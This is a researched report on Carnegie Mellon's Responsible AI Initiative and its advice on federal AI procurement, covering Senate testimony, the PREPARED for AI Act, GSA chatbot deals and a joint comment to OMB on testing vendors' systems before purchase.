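# Carnegie Mellon's Responsible AI Initiative and U.S. federal AI policy: testimony, comments and briefs

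## The initiative, its leaders and the ways they advise Washington

The Responsible AI Initiative is a programme of Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, that draws on researchers in computer science, public policy, ethics and other fields to study how artificial intelligence affects people and how institutions should use it. The university-wide initiative is based at the Block Center for Technology and Society, a research centre on technology and public policy, and has the support of the School of Computer Science, according to the Block Center's *Responsible AI*. Since 2023 its leaders and their colleagues have advised the U.S. government through Senate hearings, written comments, policy papers and meetings with members of Congress. Much of their advice is about how government agencies should decide whether they need an AI system, and how they should buy it, test it and take responsibility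 for the results.

### Why buying matters

Procurement is how an agency obtains goods or services, from working out what it needs to managing the contract afterwards. Senator Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who then chaired the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, opened a hearing on AI procurement on 14 September 2023. He said that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. The uses he listed were mostly modest, such as software that reads employee surveys at the Department of Homeland Security, weather models at the Federal Aviation Administration, and chatbots at several departments (US Senate, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, 2024, the printed hearing record).

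An agency can write into a contract that a vendor must show how it tested its software or allow later inspections, and a vendor that wants the business has to agree. This does not require Congress to pass a new law. Peters thought federal purchasing could also shape the standards by which companies build AI across the private sector, but that is much less certain. Contract terms do not bind companies that never sell to the government, and a vendor may find it cheaper to build one careful product for federal customers and another for everyone else. The terms also do not cover systems that agencies build for themselves.

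Scoping means defining the problem, the goals and the people affected before deciding whether AI is part of the solution. A use case is one specific task for which an agency uses an AI system, such as matching unemployed people with training. A request for proposals (RFP) is the document an agency publishes after deciding to buy, which states its requirements and invites vendors to bid. An impact assessment is a structured written review of whom a system could affect, how it could fail and how the agency would reduce the harm.

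Two federal bodies matter most here. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues memoranda that federal agencies must follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing AI risks.

### The people and the institution

The Block Center came first. The university announced it in February 2018 with a lead gift of $15 million from Keith Block, then president of the software company Salesforce, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Launches Block Center to Examine Societal Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2018) placed it in Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy. The center dates its founding to 2019. The Block Center's *About Us* states that Block had earlier run North American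 sales and consulting at Oracle, where Kelley is a vice president. The founding money therefore came from people who had made careers selling software to large organisations, which is relevant when weighing advice on how to deal with software vendors, though much of the advice would add to vendors' duties.

The initiative followed in spring 2022. The Observer-Reporter published the announcement on 4 April in *Responsible AI Initiative launches at Carnegie Mellon University* (2022). Rayid Ghani, who moderated the launch discussion, told the audience that the work was "very much anchored in people, in communities and societal issues", Technical.ly reported.

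Ghani holds a joint post in machine learning and public policy. He was chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and has since built AI systems with governments in health, criminal justice and human services. Hoda Heidari, who holds a chair in ethics and computational technologies, was his co-lead; infoDOCKET's *Carnegie Mellon University CMU Launches New Initiative for Human Centered AI* (2024) still listed her as such that July. An earlier Carnegie Mellon University page listed a third faculty leader, Jodi Forlizzi, who studies how people work with machines. Ramayya Krishnan, dean of Heinz College and faculty director of the Block Center, ranked above them in 2023. He also sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team to Manage AI Risk*, so he could advise the federal government independently of the initiative.

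Krishnan stepped down from the center in July 2025, and Carnegie Mellon University named Kirsten Martin, the new dean of Heinz College, interim director. Michael Luca, an economist who studies online platforms, has since taken over. Crow (2026) reported in September, in *Tech policy is at a crossroads*, that Luca wants the center to establish what a technology policy does once it is in force.

It is less clear who leads the initiative today. In November 2026, the Block Center's *Our People* page listed Forlizzi as an adviser but did not list Ghani or Heidari as staff or advisers. On his website in May 2026, Ghani listed "Co-Lead, CMU Responsible AI Initiative" as a current affiliation, but wrote in the biography just below that he "was" its co-founder and co-lead. The Block Center still describes the initiative in the present tense and advertises its "AI 101" sessions for unions, journalists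 and officials, but the newest item under its recent AI news is from May 2024.

Ghani and Krishnan are still active in the field. Ghani lists an affiliation with a research centre on measuring AI systems, which the university runs with NIST, and Krishnan planned to continue there after leaving the directorship. Ghani also lists a National Academies report on AI in state and local government among his recent work. On this evidence, the initiative survives as a name and a field of work, but its current leadership is unsettled.

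### Ways of advising

Sworn testimony is the most formal channel. At the September 2023 hearing, Peters swore in Ghani and four other witnesses, and the Senate later printed the statements and exchanges, so anyone can check who recommended what. Witnesses also speak directly to people who can write law. Expert support was useful to Peters, the chairman, who had already sponsored an Act requiring training for officials who buy AI and had two more bills pending, one to extend the training to federal managers and one to put a chief AI officer in every agency.

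A witness does not control what a hearing covers. Senator Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, devoted his opening statement to federal pressure on social media companies and the danger that AI would make censorship more efficient, and did not discuss in it how an agency should write a contract.

An agency considering a rule or plan may ask the public for written advice by publishing a request for information or comment. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, did so on AI accountability in 2023, and the initiative sent a comment to OMB in April 2024. A written comment can include more detail than senators could easily follow at a hearing, and it goes to the officials who will draft the text. However, it may be one of thousands. When the White House asked in 2025 what its AI Action Plan should contain, NITRD, the federal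 coordination office that collected the responses, counted 10,068 as relevant.

*AI in every home*, an analysis by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), named Carnegie Mellon among the many organisations that wanted more AI education, and found that the final plan clearly reflected this theme. Because so many organisations asked for the same thing, nobody can credit the result to any one of them.

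Researchers can publish a policy brief without being invited, on a subject and at a time they choose, but no official has a duty to read it. A brief may be most useful as something to cite later. Forlizzi, for example, referred senators to the initiative's January 2023 brief nine months after it came out.

Private briefings and roundtables let legislators ask elementary questions without an audience, which is useful in a technical field. They seldom leave a transcript, so outsiders can rarely trace what came of them. Expert workshops are partly public. In February 2024 the initiative co-hosted one to help NIST write guidelines on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its faults. Carnegie Mellon University's *News* offered the videos and a white paper.

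### Who speaks for whom

Readers can easily confuse the views of a professor, the initiative, the Block Center and the university. The Senate's witness list gave Ghani's professorship as his affiliation, and Peters mentioned the initiative only when introducing him. Ghani cited his own experience and offered "my recommendations", so he was testifying as a scholar, and his testimony does not commit Carnegie Mellon. The initiative spoke in its own name in the January 2023 brief and the OMB comment.

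The memorandum for the incoming administration, *The United States Government's Role in Harnessing Technology for Future Prosperity*, comes from the Block Center. Its contributors include Krishnan and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, but not Ghani, Heidari or Forlizzi. The university answered the White House's 2025 request as an institution, with two officials from its research office as the contacts.

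The main documents, with the speaker in each case, are these:

- **January 2023:** *Toward AI Accountability*, a policy brief (the initiative).
- **12 September 2023:** testimony on transparency in AI to a Senate Commerce subcommittee (Krishnan).
- **14 September 2023:** testimony on buying AI to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (Ghani).
- **24 October 2023:** written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on innovation (Forlizzi).
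- **April 2024:** comment to OMB (the initiative).
- **For the administration of January 2025:** transition memorandum (the Block Center).
- **15 March 2025:** response to the request for information on the AI Action Plan (the university).

The leading request in Carnegie Mellon University's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025) is for national investment in "embodied AI", meaning robots, autonomous vehicles and automated laboratories. The ethics chapter calls for mandatory testing and documentation, disclosure of a system's limits, audits by independent researchers, and rules that assign liability according to how much control each party had. It also warns against regulation heavy enough to stifle progress. These are the priorities of a large research university with a famous robotics programme, and they can't be attributed to the initiative.

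The speakers sometimes reuse one another's ideas. The university proposed retraining workers for AI through an equivalent of the "GI Bill", the law that paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, in nearly the same words as the Block Center's memorandum. The university also called for building ethics into "ideation and problem formulation", which closely follows what Forlizzi had told the Senate in 2023.

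### The roundtables of September 2023

Ghani, Heidari, Krishnan and Mitchell met two groups from the House of Representatives on 27 September 2023, two weeks after Ghani testified. One was the AI working group of the New Democrat Coalition, an alliance of centrist Democrats, and the other was the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus. Representative Susie Lee of Nevada facilitated the meetings. She holds two degrees from Carnegie Mellon and was then whip of the coalition and vice-chair of the caucus, which helps explain the invitation.

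Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers* reports that the four presented research and tools from the center, talked about how AI might include more people and improve their lives, and took questions. Lee said afterwards that the conversations had "bridged divides across the aisle". Steve Wray, the center's executive director, spoke of serving as "a go-to resource for policymakers". Neither mentioned a bill or a specific recommendation. The meetings are best understood as a way to build relationships, so that members know which expert to call when a bill comes up.

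### Forlizzi's briefing on AI and work

Forlizzi's appearance at an AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023 left a much fuller written record. According to the Senate AI Working Group, four senators, led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine of these forums that autumn to educate the Senate on AI. Forlizzi spoke about workers at the forum on innovation, alongside AI companies, venture capital firms and labour leaders, although there was a separate forum on the workforce.

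Forlizzi (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate*, began by saying that nearly 85% of companies' AI projects fail before deployment and nearly 40% of the rest fail afterwards, which would leave about nine successes in every hundred. These figures deserve caution, because her footnote for them leads to a newspaper article about layoffs at Amazon, but her account of the causes does not depend on the exact numbers. She wrote that some systems never perform well enough, while others cost more than they earn or give their intended users no reason to adopt them, which she said was true of most AI built for clinicians. Still others turn out to invade privacy or treat groups unfairly, often when it is too late to change course.

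Forlizzi's own evidence came from a study of hotel housekeeping that she was conducting with UNITE HERE, the largest hospitality union in the country, with money from the National Science Foundation. Many hotels now use algorithmic managers, software that assigns each housekeeper the next room to clean. When housekeepers choose the order themselves, they do it in a way that reduces the physical strain. The software sends them back and forth along corridors and between floors with carts weighing 200 to 300 pounds. It also assigns several check-out rooms in a row, each needing a heavy clean, while a housekeeper would alternate them with rooms that need only fresh sheets and towels. Housekeepers repeatedly told the researchers that the system "wastes my time". The job now requires digital skills and better English, but comes with little or no extra training or pay.

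Four recommendations followed.

1. **Bring workers into design, development, training and deployment.** Forlizzi's team heard different and sometimes conflicting accounts from the housekeepers, the managers who assign rooms, hotel management and the software's maker. A developer who asks only one of them will build for that one.
2. **Develop a process for sustainable AI, and learn which lessons generalise.** She wanted federal research here, probably sector by sector. In an earlier study she had watched a robot do the same job in two identically built wings of one hospital. Staff caring for cancer patients and staff caring for new mothers saw its service very differently, because their work differed.
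3. **Consider responsibility from the start of product development.** A team should set out, before it builds anything, what value the product creates and for whom, whose data it uses, whom it could hurt and by what risk.
4. **Make training in digital literacy easy to get.** Existing courses help people into a first job. They do less for a housekeeper of twenty years' standing who did not grow up with computers.

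The first recommendation has the strongest case because the harm is concrete and the people who could have predicted it already worked there. But Forlizzi's statement relies on interviews and observation. She gave no count of extra steps, injuries or rooms cleaned, and a hotel owner could reply that the software pays for itself elsewhere. Her remedies are also mild. She asked for research, methods and training money, but proposed no rule requiring employers to consult anyone. Government purchasing is one way to introduce such a requirement, since an agency can make consultation a condition of its own projects.

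The senators published their roadmap for AI legislation on 15 May 2024. The accompanying record includes Forlizzi's statement. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Experts Lent Expertise to New U.S. Artificial Intelligence 'Roadmap'*, Theresa Mayer, the university's vice president for research, welcomed seeing "our faculty's expertise reflected in these recommendations". The roadmap gave Senate committees a direction for drafting bills but put no duty on any agency or employer.

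## Defining the problem and the values before buying AI

Ghani gave this advice most fully in his written testimony to Peters's Senate committee on 14 September 2023. He complained that agencies tend to try to buy "AI" before they have scoped the problem or established that they need AI. He thought policymakers had neglected scoping and procurement, even as NIST and others wrote guidance covering a system's whole life. In his view, better procurement could prevent many of the harms that people otherwise notice only after deployment.

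### From a problem to a specification

Ghani's example was a system that matches unemployed people with training courses. Its main requirements come from the purpose of the training programme. The system should help more of the people it serves find work, avoid repeating existing disparities in who gets trained and hired, and be useful to both counsellors and unemployed people. A vendor's accuracy score doesn't measure any of these. Software could predict very well who will find a job and still waste the programme's money by giving places to people who would have found one anyway. Ghani warned that a system built purely for efficiency may leave behind those who are "more difficult or costly to help".

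He then argued that an AI system optimises whatever its developers tell it to. Developers make hundreds of design choices, and if the agency has not stated its goals, they end up choosing the goals too. The agency therefore has to specify what the system should optimise, which mistakes are worse than others, and by how much. Loan officers and caseworkers already make such judgments without stating them, and one person's may differ from another's.

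Ghani said that algorithms are neither inherently biased nor unbiased, which implies that bias depends heavily on design. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who testified beside him, pointed out that credit-scoring tools are less accurate for low-income minority groups because their credit histories contain too little data. Even an agency that stated its goals perfectly could get a poor system if it lacked enough data.

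### What a mistake costs

Ghani used lending to show what it means to put a price on mistakes, but gave no figures. The ones below are invented.

Suppose that refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs A, and lending to one who defaults costs B. If an applicant's probability of default is p, lending has an expected cost of p × B and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Refusing is cheaper when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which simplifies to p > A/(A + B).

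With A = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 25% chance of default. Lending to all of them produces about 25 defaults, for a total harm of 100. Refusing them all turns away about 75 people who would have repaid, for a total harm of 75, so the system refuses. If someone decides that wrongly refusing a good borrower is twice as bad as first assumed, A becomes 2 and the threshold rises to 0.33. The harm from refusing is now 150, while the harm from lending is still 100, so all 100 applicants get their loans, even though the data and predictions haven't changed. This is a strong argument for not leaving the choice of A and B to the developer. However, the formula works only if the predicted probabilities are right, which is where Li's point about thin credit histories matters.

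Ghani also wrote that an agency may have to specify these costs for people of different gender, race, income or education. A lending agency that took this literally and set A separately for each race or gender would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders, including government lenders, to discriminate by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. If A were 1 for one race and 2 for another, two applicants with the same 25% risk would get opposite decisions because of their race. The Act makes an exception for certain credit programmes that serve disadvantaged people, but an ordinary lending model does not qualify. Income and education do not have the same protection, although the Act does forbid discrimination against applicants because their income comes from public assistance.

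A more defensible reading is that an agency can ask how a wrongful refusal affects people in different groups, use the answers to choose one threshold for everybody, and then check whether the errors affect some groups more than others. Even that check is legally complicated, because federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race or sex, with mortgages the main exception. Ghani did not discuss these limits, which make lending an awkward example, though his general point still holds.

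### The steps and the paperwork

Ghani described five steps, and wanted the procurement process to hold vendors to account at each of them:

1. Define the goals, including the social outcomes and values, together with the people concerned.
2. Translate the goals into technical requirements.
3. Build a system that meets the requirements, and document the design choices with evidence for them.
4. Run a trial before deployment, to show that the system achieves the original goals.
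5. Monitor the system for as long as the agency uses it, including the human decisions that follow from its output.

He recommended that agencies buy AI for specific use cases, work from common requirements and templates, involve affected communities from the start of a project, and give procurement staff training and tools. He conceded that the first two recommendations may look contradictory, but argued that agencies can ask every vendor for the same kinds of evidence while the goals and the standard of success vary with the use case.

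The RFP template he proposed would cover:

- what the developers designed the system to optimise, and how they built it;
- which tests they ran, and for which people the system works or fails;
- how long the trials lasted, and whether performance changed over time;
- the risks, and a plan to reduce each one;
- any extra data, such as race, gender or income, that the agency needs in order to measure fairness;
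- a way to compare the system with the human decisions it would support or replace;
- how the vendor will explain results, so that people harmed by a decision can challenge it;
- a plan for continued improvement.

The comparison with human decisions may be the most useful item. A 10% error rate looks better to an agency that knows its own staff get 20% of decisions wrong, but an agency may not know its staff's error rate until it has to write the RFP.

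Ghani also wanted each RFP to include a first project phase in which developers, officials and the affected community settle the values and goals. This is in tension with his opening complaint, because by then the agency has already hired a vendor to build something, and the vendor has little reason to conclude that the agency doesn't need AI. The contract would need to let the agency end the project easily.

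He also listed pitfalls. Agencies lock themselves into long contracts they do not need. They buy systems that cannot take in new data, export data for analysis, work with other agencies' software or adapt as needs change. They discover later that scaling or customising the product costs extra. They write contracts around trivial measures such as uptime, the share of time a system is running.

Ghani's timetable had three phases but no dates or budget. Universities and other outside organisations would first help write guidelines and train staff. Agencies would then develop more rigorous processes and tools with help, and eventually build their own expertise. Ghani works for a university that already trains officials in this field, so the first phase would bring business to institutions like his. That phase is still a sensible place to start for agencies that lack the expertise.

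### What the senators asked

In the US Senate transcript, Ghani expanded on the written statement when Peters asked which contract terms governments were missing. He recalled working with police departments on early intervention systems, which try to identify officers likely to use unjustified force. The RFPs for these products covered login access and uptime, but not whether the systems reduced police shootings. "We do the easy thing, and we forget the hard stuff," he said. Shootings are rare enough that one department might wait years to see whether a system had made any difference, so its contract would need some earlier sign of success.

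Peters then asked whether agencies could share one set of requirements. Ghani guessed that they could standardise about 80%, mainly the questions put to vendors and the process for checking the answers. The remaining 20% would be the values, which depend on the service. Ghani asked whether a service should improve people's lives or save money, and who decides when it can't do both, but he didn't answer. His testimony calls for including all the stakeholders but doesn't say how to resolve disagreements between them.

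Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, had the same difficulty when he asked the panel to define responsible use of AI. After a long pause, Devaki Raj, founder of the computer-vision company CrowdAI, spoke of equal protection and equal benefit. Li said the definition depends on the use, and Ghani did not offer one.

On auditing, Ghani announced three stages:

- **The values.** Before the purchase, someone checks whether the goals the agency has set are the right ones.
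- **The technology.** During procurement, someone checks how the vendor built the system to serve those goals.
- **The system in use.** After deployment, someone checks how the software changes the decisions of the people who use it.

He then added the outcomes for the public and ended by counting "four pieces". All of this would continue as long as the system ran. The stage after deployment is easy to neglect, because testing the software alone cannot show whether officials ignore its advice or follow it blindly.

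Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked whether companies should have to tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them. Ghani agreed, but thought recourse mattered more. He pointed to the adverse action notices that lenders must send when they refuse credit. He said the bank explains the refusal, the applicant fixes the problem, and the bank then grants the loan. The law requires only the explanation, but a stated reason still gives people something to contest. An agency could write the same duty to explain into a contract for AI.

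Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, a Democrat and former programmer, asked about skills. Ghani preferred training staff within each department to relying on a central technology team, because a central team could never learn every agency's work. He argued that AI is not a generic tool, either in how it is set up or in how it is used, and said "it is not Microsoft Office". He admitted that good training is expensive and hard to scale, since people need real problems, real data and experts to help them.

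### Where the other witnesses differed

Raj gave the senators an example of a misleading test. CrowdAI had built a detector for remote airstrips used by drug traffickers in South America. It found 100% of the airstrips, but it also flagged large numbers of dirt roads. To use invented numbers, if a region had 10 airstrips and the detector found them all but flagged 500 places, 98% of its alerts would be false, and an analyst would have to check all 500. In Ghani's terms, nobody had given enough weight to false alarms. Raj concluded in *Written Testimony* that agencies should look at individual results as well as overall scores.

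She also explained why test results at purchase may not hold later. CrowdAI mapped wildfires for the California Air National Guard with models that worked well in the northern forests. When a fire broke out in a suburban area and the drone carried a different sensor, the company had to retrain its models. It had already written retraining into the contract to avoid a delay during a disaster.

Raj disagreed with Ghani on where to begin. She suggested that agencies look at the data they already have and pick easy problems it could help solve. This is practical and avoids buying systems that no data can support. But it also risks automating whatever is easy, which is close to the habit Ghani was criticising. An agency could first choose a problem worth solving, then apply Raj's test.

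William Roberts, who had run acquisitions at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the outcome depended on contracting officers, the officials who negotiate and sign federal contracts. He thought they needed to know the technology, the AI market and the relevant contract law, including who owns the data and the trained model. For civilian agencies, a recent law covered only the technology. He wanted mandatory AI training for everyone entering the acquisition workforce.

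In *Written Testimony*, Roberts summed up his method as "Contract fast. Iterate Often. Fail Early." Buyers would pay for results in short phases and stop when a project was not working, an option that Ghani's first project phase lacks. Roberts wrote that vague terms on responsible use are meaningless, while very restrictive ones may scare off good companies, which he considered perhaps the worse problem. Many of his own projects had carried little risk. Ghani's full list of questions would be excessive for software that sorts invoices, and Ghani himself said that the list should vary with the system's impact.

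Senator Rand Paul and his invited witness, the journalist Michael Shellenberger, raised a more basic objection. They feared censorship and saw government control of AI as the main danger. "It is not the tool, it is the corruption of power," Paul said. He doubted that contracts or transparency could help when senators did not agree on the meaning of the First Amendment and defence agencies would not give him unclassified documents. Shellenberger asked for much stricter oversight of federal programmes, and for users to control the tools that filter what they read.

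Paul relied partly on an appeals court ruling from the week before, which found that officials had probably coerced social media companies. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. But Paul's objection does not depend on that case. Ghani's process makes a vendor build what serves the agency's goals, and if those goals are bad, a system that serves them well is worse than one that serves them poorly. The audit of values is the part of his plan that could catch this, but he did not say who should carry it out, and an agency that audits its own values will probably approve of them.

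### Chatbots for everyone

Federal buying has since moved in a direction that Ghani advised against. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, began offering them general-purpose chatbots at token prices through a programme called OneGov. The first deals are now giving way to new terms:

- **OpenAI's ChatGPT.** The original price of $1 per agency ended on 30 September 2026. Agencies now get half off their usage until 31 December 2028, with no access fee or spending commitment, as Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reported. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* extends the offer to state, local and tribal governments.
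- **Anthropic's Claude.** GSA announced a 40% discount on usage, with no minimum purchase, on 27 October 2026, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.
- **Google's Gemini.** The offer of $0.47 per agency for a year expired on 15 November 2026, and Google then extended its deal again, as Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported.

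None of these deals starts from a use case. That is defensible when employees use a chatbot to draft letters or summarise reports, because it is then rather like Microsoft Office, despite what Ghani said in 2023. No agency could list every such task in advance, and a separate RFP for each would cost more than the software. But if a caseworker asks the same chatbot whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, the agency has acquired a decision system without setting its goals, testing it on applicants or deciding which mistakes are worse. An agency can buy cheap general access and still follow Ghani's advice if it treats each use of the chatbot for such decisions as a separate project with its own trial.

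Under the new terms, agencies no longer have to commit to spending anything, which avoids one of the pitfalls he identified, but they may still face another, hidden costs. Wilkinson noted that agencies had come to depend on promotional prices and that, according to the research firm Gartner, usage-based bills are hard to predict. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

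GSA credits OneGov's AI tools with $1.4 billion in savings, but a discount on software doesn't show that any public service has improved. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a post on a small news site, reports that OpenAI must give GSA figures on usage and savings, with a progress check after one year. If GSA measures only usage and savings, it is repeating the mistake of the police RFPs.

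### The PREPARED for AI Act

Peters tried to put safeguards for buying AI into law. He and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act on 11 June 2024. The version that Peters took through committee, in the text of the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act*, has a good deal in common with Ghani's testimony:

| Ghani's testimony | PREPARED for AI Act |
|---|---|
| Buy for a specific use case | Vendors disclose the purpose for which they intended the AI |
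| Common procurement templates | OMB writes a model procurement template |
| Evidence of tests and failures | Vendors document evaluation methods and known limitations |
| A trial before deployment | Agencies test in "an operational, real-world setting" |
| Continuous monitoring | Agencies keep testing, and review their risk measures every year |
| Communities take part from the inception | Agencies consult communities before deployment, "if appropriate" |

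Most of these duties applied only to high-risk use cases, chiefly those in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision affecting someone's rights or safety. They would not cover a chatbot used to draft letters, but they would cover the same chatbot if its answers largely determined who received a benefit. This is a workable way to apply Ghani's advice to general-purpose products. The bill follows the testimony least closely on participation, which an agency could skip by judging it inappropriate. It also omits the testimony's most distinctive idea, that agencies should state how serious each kind of mistake would be.

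Similar provisions do not prove that Ghani influenced the bill, since other witnesses had also asked for testing and retraining. To make its case, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), the report accompanying the bill, cites news investigations, a consultancy and a privacy group, but not Ghani. One of its examples is a translation tool that led an immigration court to wrongly deny asylum to a Pashto-speaking Afghan.

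The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and IBM's federal business supported the bill, according to a press release from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The committee approved it 8 to 3 on 31 July 2024, with Paul, Lankford and Rick Scott of Florida voting against it. The bill required an AI officer in every agency. Lankford had objected to that idea at the 2023 hearing, comparing it to appointing a screwdriver representative whose job would be to find more uses for screwdrivers.

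FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act* lists the bill's last action as placement on the Senate calendar on 16 December 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, leaving federal AI purchasing governed largely by OMB memoranda, which a new administration can replace without a vote in Congress.

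## Finding, testing and contracting for AI in government purchases

In spring 2024 OMB was preparing one of those memoranda and asked for advice. On 28 March it had issued M-24-10, its rules for how agencies use AI, with extra safeguards for systems that affect people's rights or safety. An executive order gave OMB 180 days to write matching rules for contracts. Its request for information, in the Federal Register (2024), contained ten questions. Responses were limited to eight pages and due by 29 April.

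The initiative and the University of Pittsburgh's Institute for Cyber Law, Policy and Security replied jointly on 26 April. Their comment (Carnegie Mellon University and University of Pittsburgh, 2024) fills all eight pages and answers three of the questions: what access vendors should give agencies, who should test a system, and how to protect privacy and civil rights. Heidari was one of eight contributors. The team relied on interviews, whereas Ghani had drawn on his own experience.

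### Evidence from city governments

By then the team had interviewed 17 employees of six U.S. cities, with populations from under 50,000 to more than a million. Such a sample can show that a problem occurs and how it comes about, but not how common it is, even in cities. Federal agencies use the same kinds of office software as cities, so an unannounced update could easily surprise them too. But they are much larger customers with more power over vendors, so a city's failure to get answers is weaker evidence that an agency would fail.

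The finished study, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), added a city and two interviewees, for a total of 19 employees in seven cities. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each and took place between December 2023 and June 2024. Two researchers coded each transcript, and the team checked the accounts against the cities' handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. The researchers reached the cities through personal contacts because employees were wary of speaking openly to strangers, and this skewed the sample towards large cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people. The team interviewed no vendors, so the study has only the employees' side of complaints that vendors had refused requests they considered reasonable. The Block Center's Responsible AI Seed Fund supported the project.

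The study found that cities buy AI under the same rules they use to buy school buses, and that those rules largely determine who reviews a system before the city buys it. Vendors often withheld basic facts, citing intellectual property. Employees who could refuse a purchase did better. One IT director's city required an AI review, so she turned down a product when the vendor told her its performance data were proprietary. In some other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

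Johnson and her co-authors also concluded that cities get most of their AI without a formal competition. This is an impression from interviews that described many such cases, as the team did not count purchases.

### Recognising that a purchase contains AI

A buyer first has to know that a product contains AI, and most of the employees interviewed for the comment found this hard. Suppliers used routine updates to add generative AI tools to word processors and other office programs that cities already had under contract. The officials responsible for AI often learned of this only when a user noticed. One employee described thousands of existing applications that receive new features and security patches without going through procurement again.

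Another city had hired a company to grade its streets so that the worst would get construction money first. A council member noticed that the grades directed investment to some of the wealthiest districts. The city then discovered that the company had used a proprietary AI model to produce the grades. Nobody had asked about AI, because the city was buying a professional service, not software.

The team therefore recommended that procurement staff ask about AI in every purchase, including services, and that agencies train staff with plain definitions and examples. Asking takes little effort, but the answer depends on what the vendor counts as AI. A company that ranked streets with a simple statistical formula could truthfully say it used no AI and still send the money to the wrong districts. The council member found the problem by looking at the results, a check that works whether or not the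 vendor used AI.

### Assessing the impact and questioning the tests

M-24-10 already required impact assessments for AI that affects rights or safety. The comment mainly advised agencies to start these assessments before they have a vendor in mind. Staff would work out whom the system could affect and how it could fail, with help from people who know the affected communities. One city's chief data officer brought in the chief diversity officer to help assess policing technologies such as facial recognition. Another city asked for views at neighbourhood association meetings.

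The answers then shape the RFP. For instance, if the assessment shows that the agency must keep sole ownership of its data, that becomes a requirement. After the agency chooses a vendor, the two update the assessment together with what the vendor knows about the training data and the system's weak points.

This order fixes a weakness in Ghani's plan, which put the discussion of values after the agency had hired someone to build the system. An early assessment can help the agency end a bad project before spending much on it. But the assessment is partly guesswork, because nobody yet knows which system the agency will buy, so the second round is essential.

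The next step is to question the vendor's test results. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh described a city with a large Vietnamese population that wanted a translation tool. The vendor assured the city that it had trained and tested the tool on Vietnamese, but after the purchase the tool performed poorly because it had not learned the dialect residents used.

A vendor's accurate test score can mislead a buyer if the test data don't match the population the tool will serve. Suppose a tool translates 95% of sentences correctly in dialect A and 50% in dialect B. If 95% of the vendor's test sentences are in dialect A, the overall score is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 93%. In a city where 80% of the sentences are in dialect B, the same tool scores 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 50%, or 59%. The comment therefore advised buyers to ask what data the vendor used, when and from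 which population the data were collected, and which groups in the agency's own population the data might under-represent.

Even when vendors answer questions about their models, employees may not know how to judge the answers. A privacy specialist in the later study said her department asked vendors for a model's R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that the model accounts for, but did not know what value was good. Employees wanted clear thresholds, which existing guidance leaves each city to set.

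General benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare AI models, raise a similar problem. A model may do well on multiple-choice bar exam questions and still be unfit for use in a government office. The comment cited a New York City chatbot that advised business owners to break the law. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but an exam score still doesn't show whether a chatbot knows the rules of a particular housing programme.

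### Trials and public benchmarks

The researchers proposed trying a system before buying it. One city pays vendors for small prototypes that last weeks or months. A prototype can't connect to the city's data systems, and the vendor must destroy any data from it afterwards. In one trial, a chatbot for residents began to make things up and respond in unexpected ways, which the city discovered before committing to a long contract. Johnson and colleagues later noted that in ordinary purchases, cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, and that several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

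A short trial finds frequent faults more reliably than rare ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of 1,000 conversations, a trial of 300 conversations has about a 74% chance of missing it (0.999³⁰⁰). Keeping the prototype away from city data protects residents, but it prevents the trial from testing tasks that need those data. The city therefore still needs to monitor the system after buying it.

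Trials also take work, and every agency would have to run its own. The comment proposed that federal agencies build shared benchmarks for specific public tasks, such as answering residents' questions about services. These would follow the example of NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, in which vendors fit their systems to a common interface, the systems run on the same data, and NIST publishes a ranking of the results. City employees wanted something similar for licence plate readers, voice recognition and translation.

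This would help small buyers most, since they can't afford to test five products themselves. Face recognition is unusually easy to test, though, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. To test answers about housing benefit, somebody has to write the correct answers and update them when the rules change. A national translation benchmark could also repeat the Vietnamese mistake unless it reported results for each dialect separately.

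### Notice and opt-out clauses

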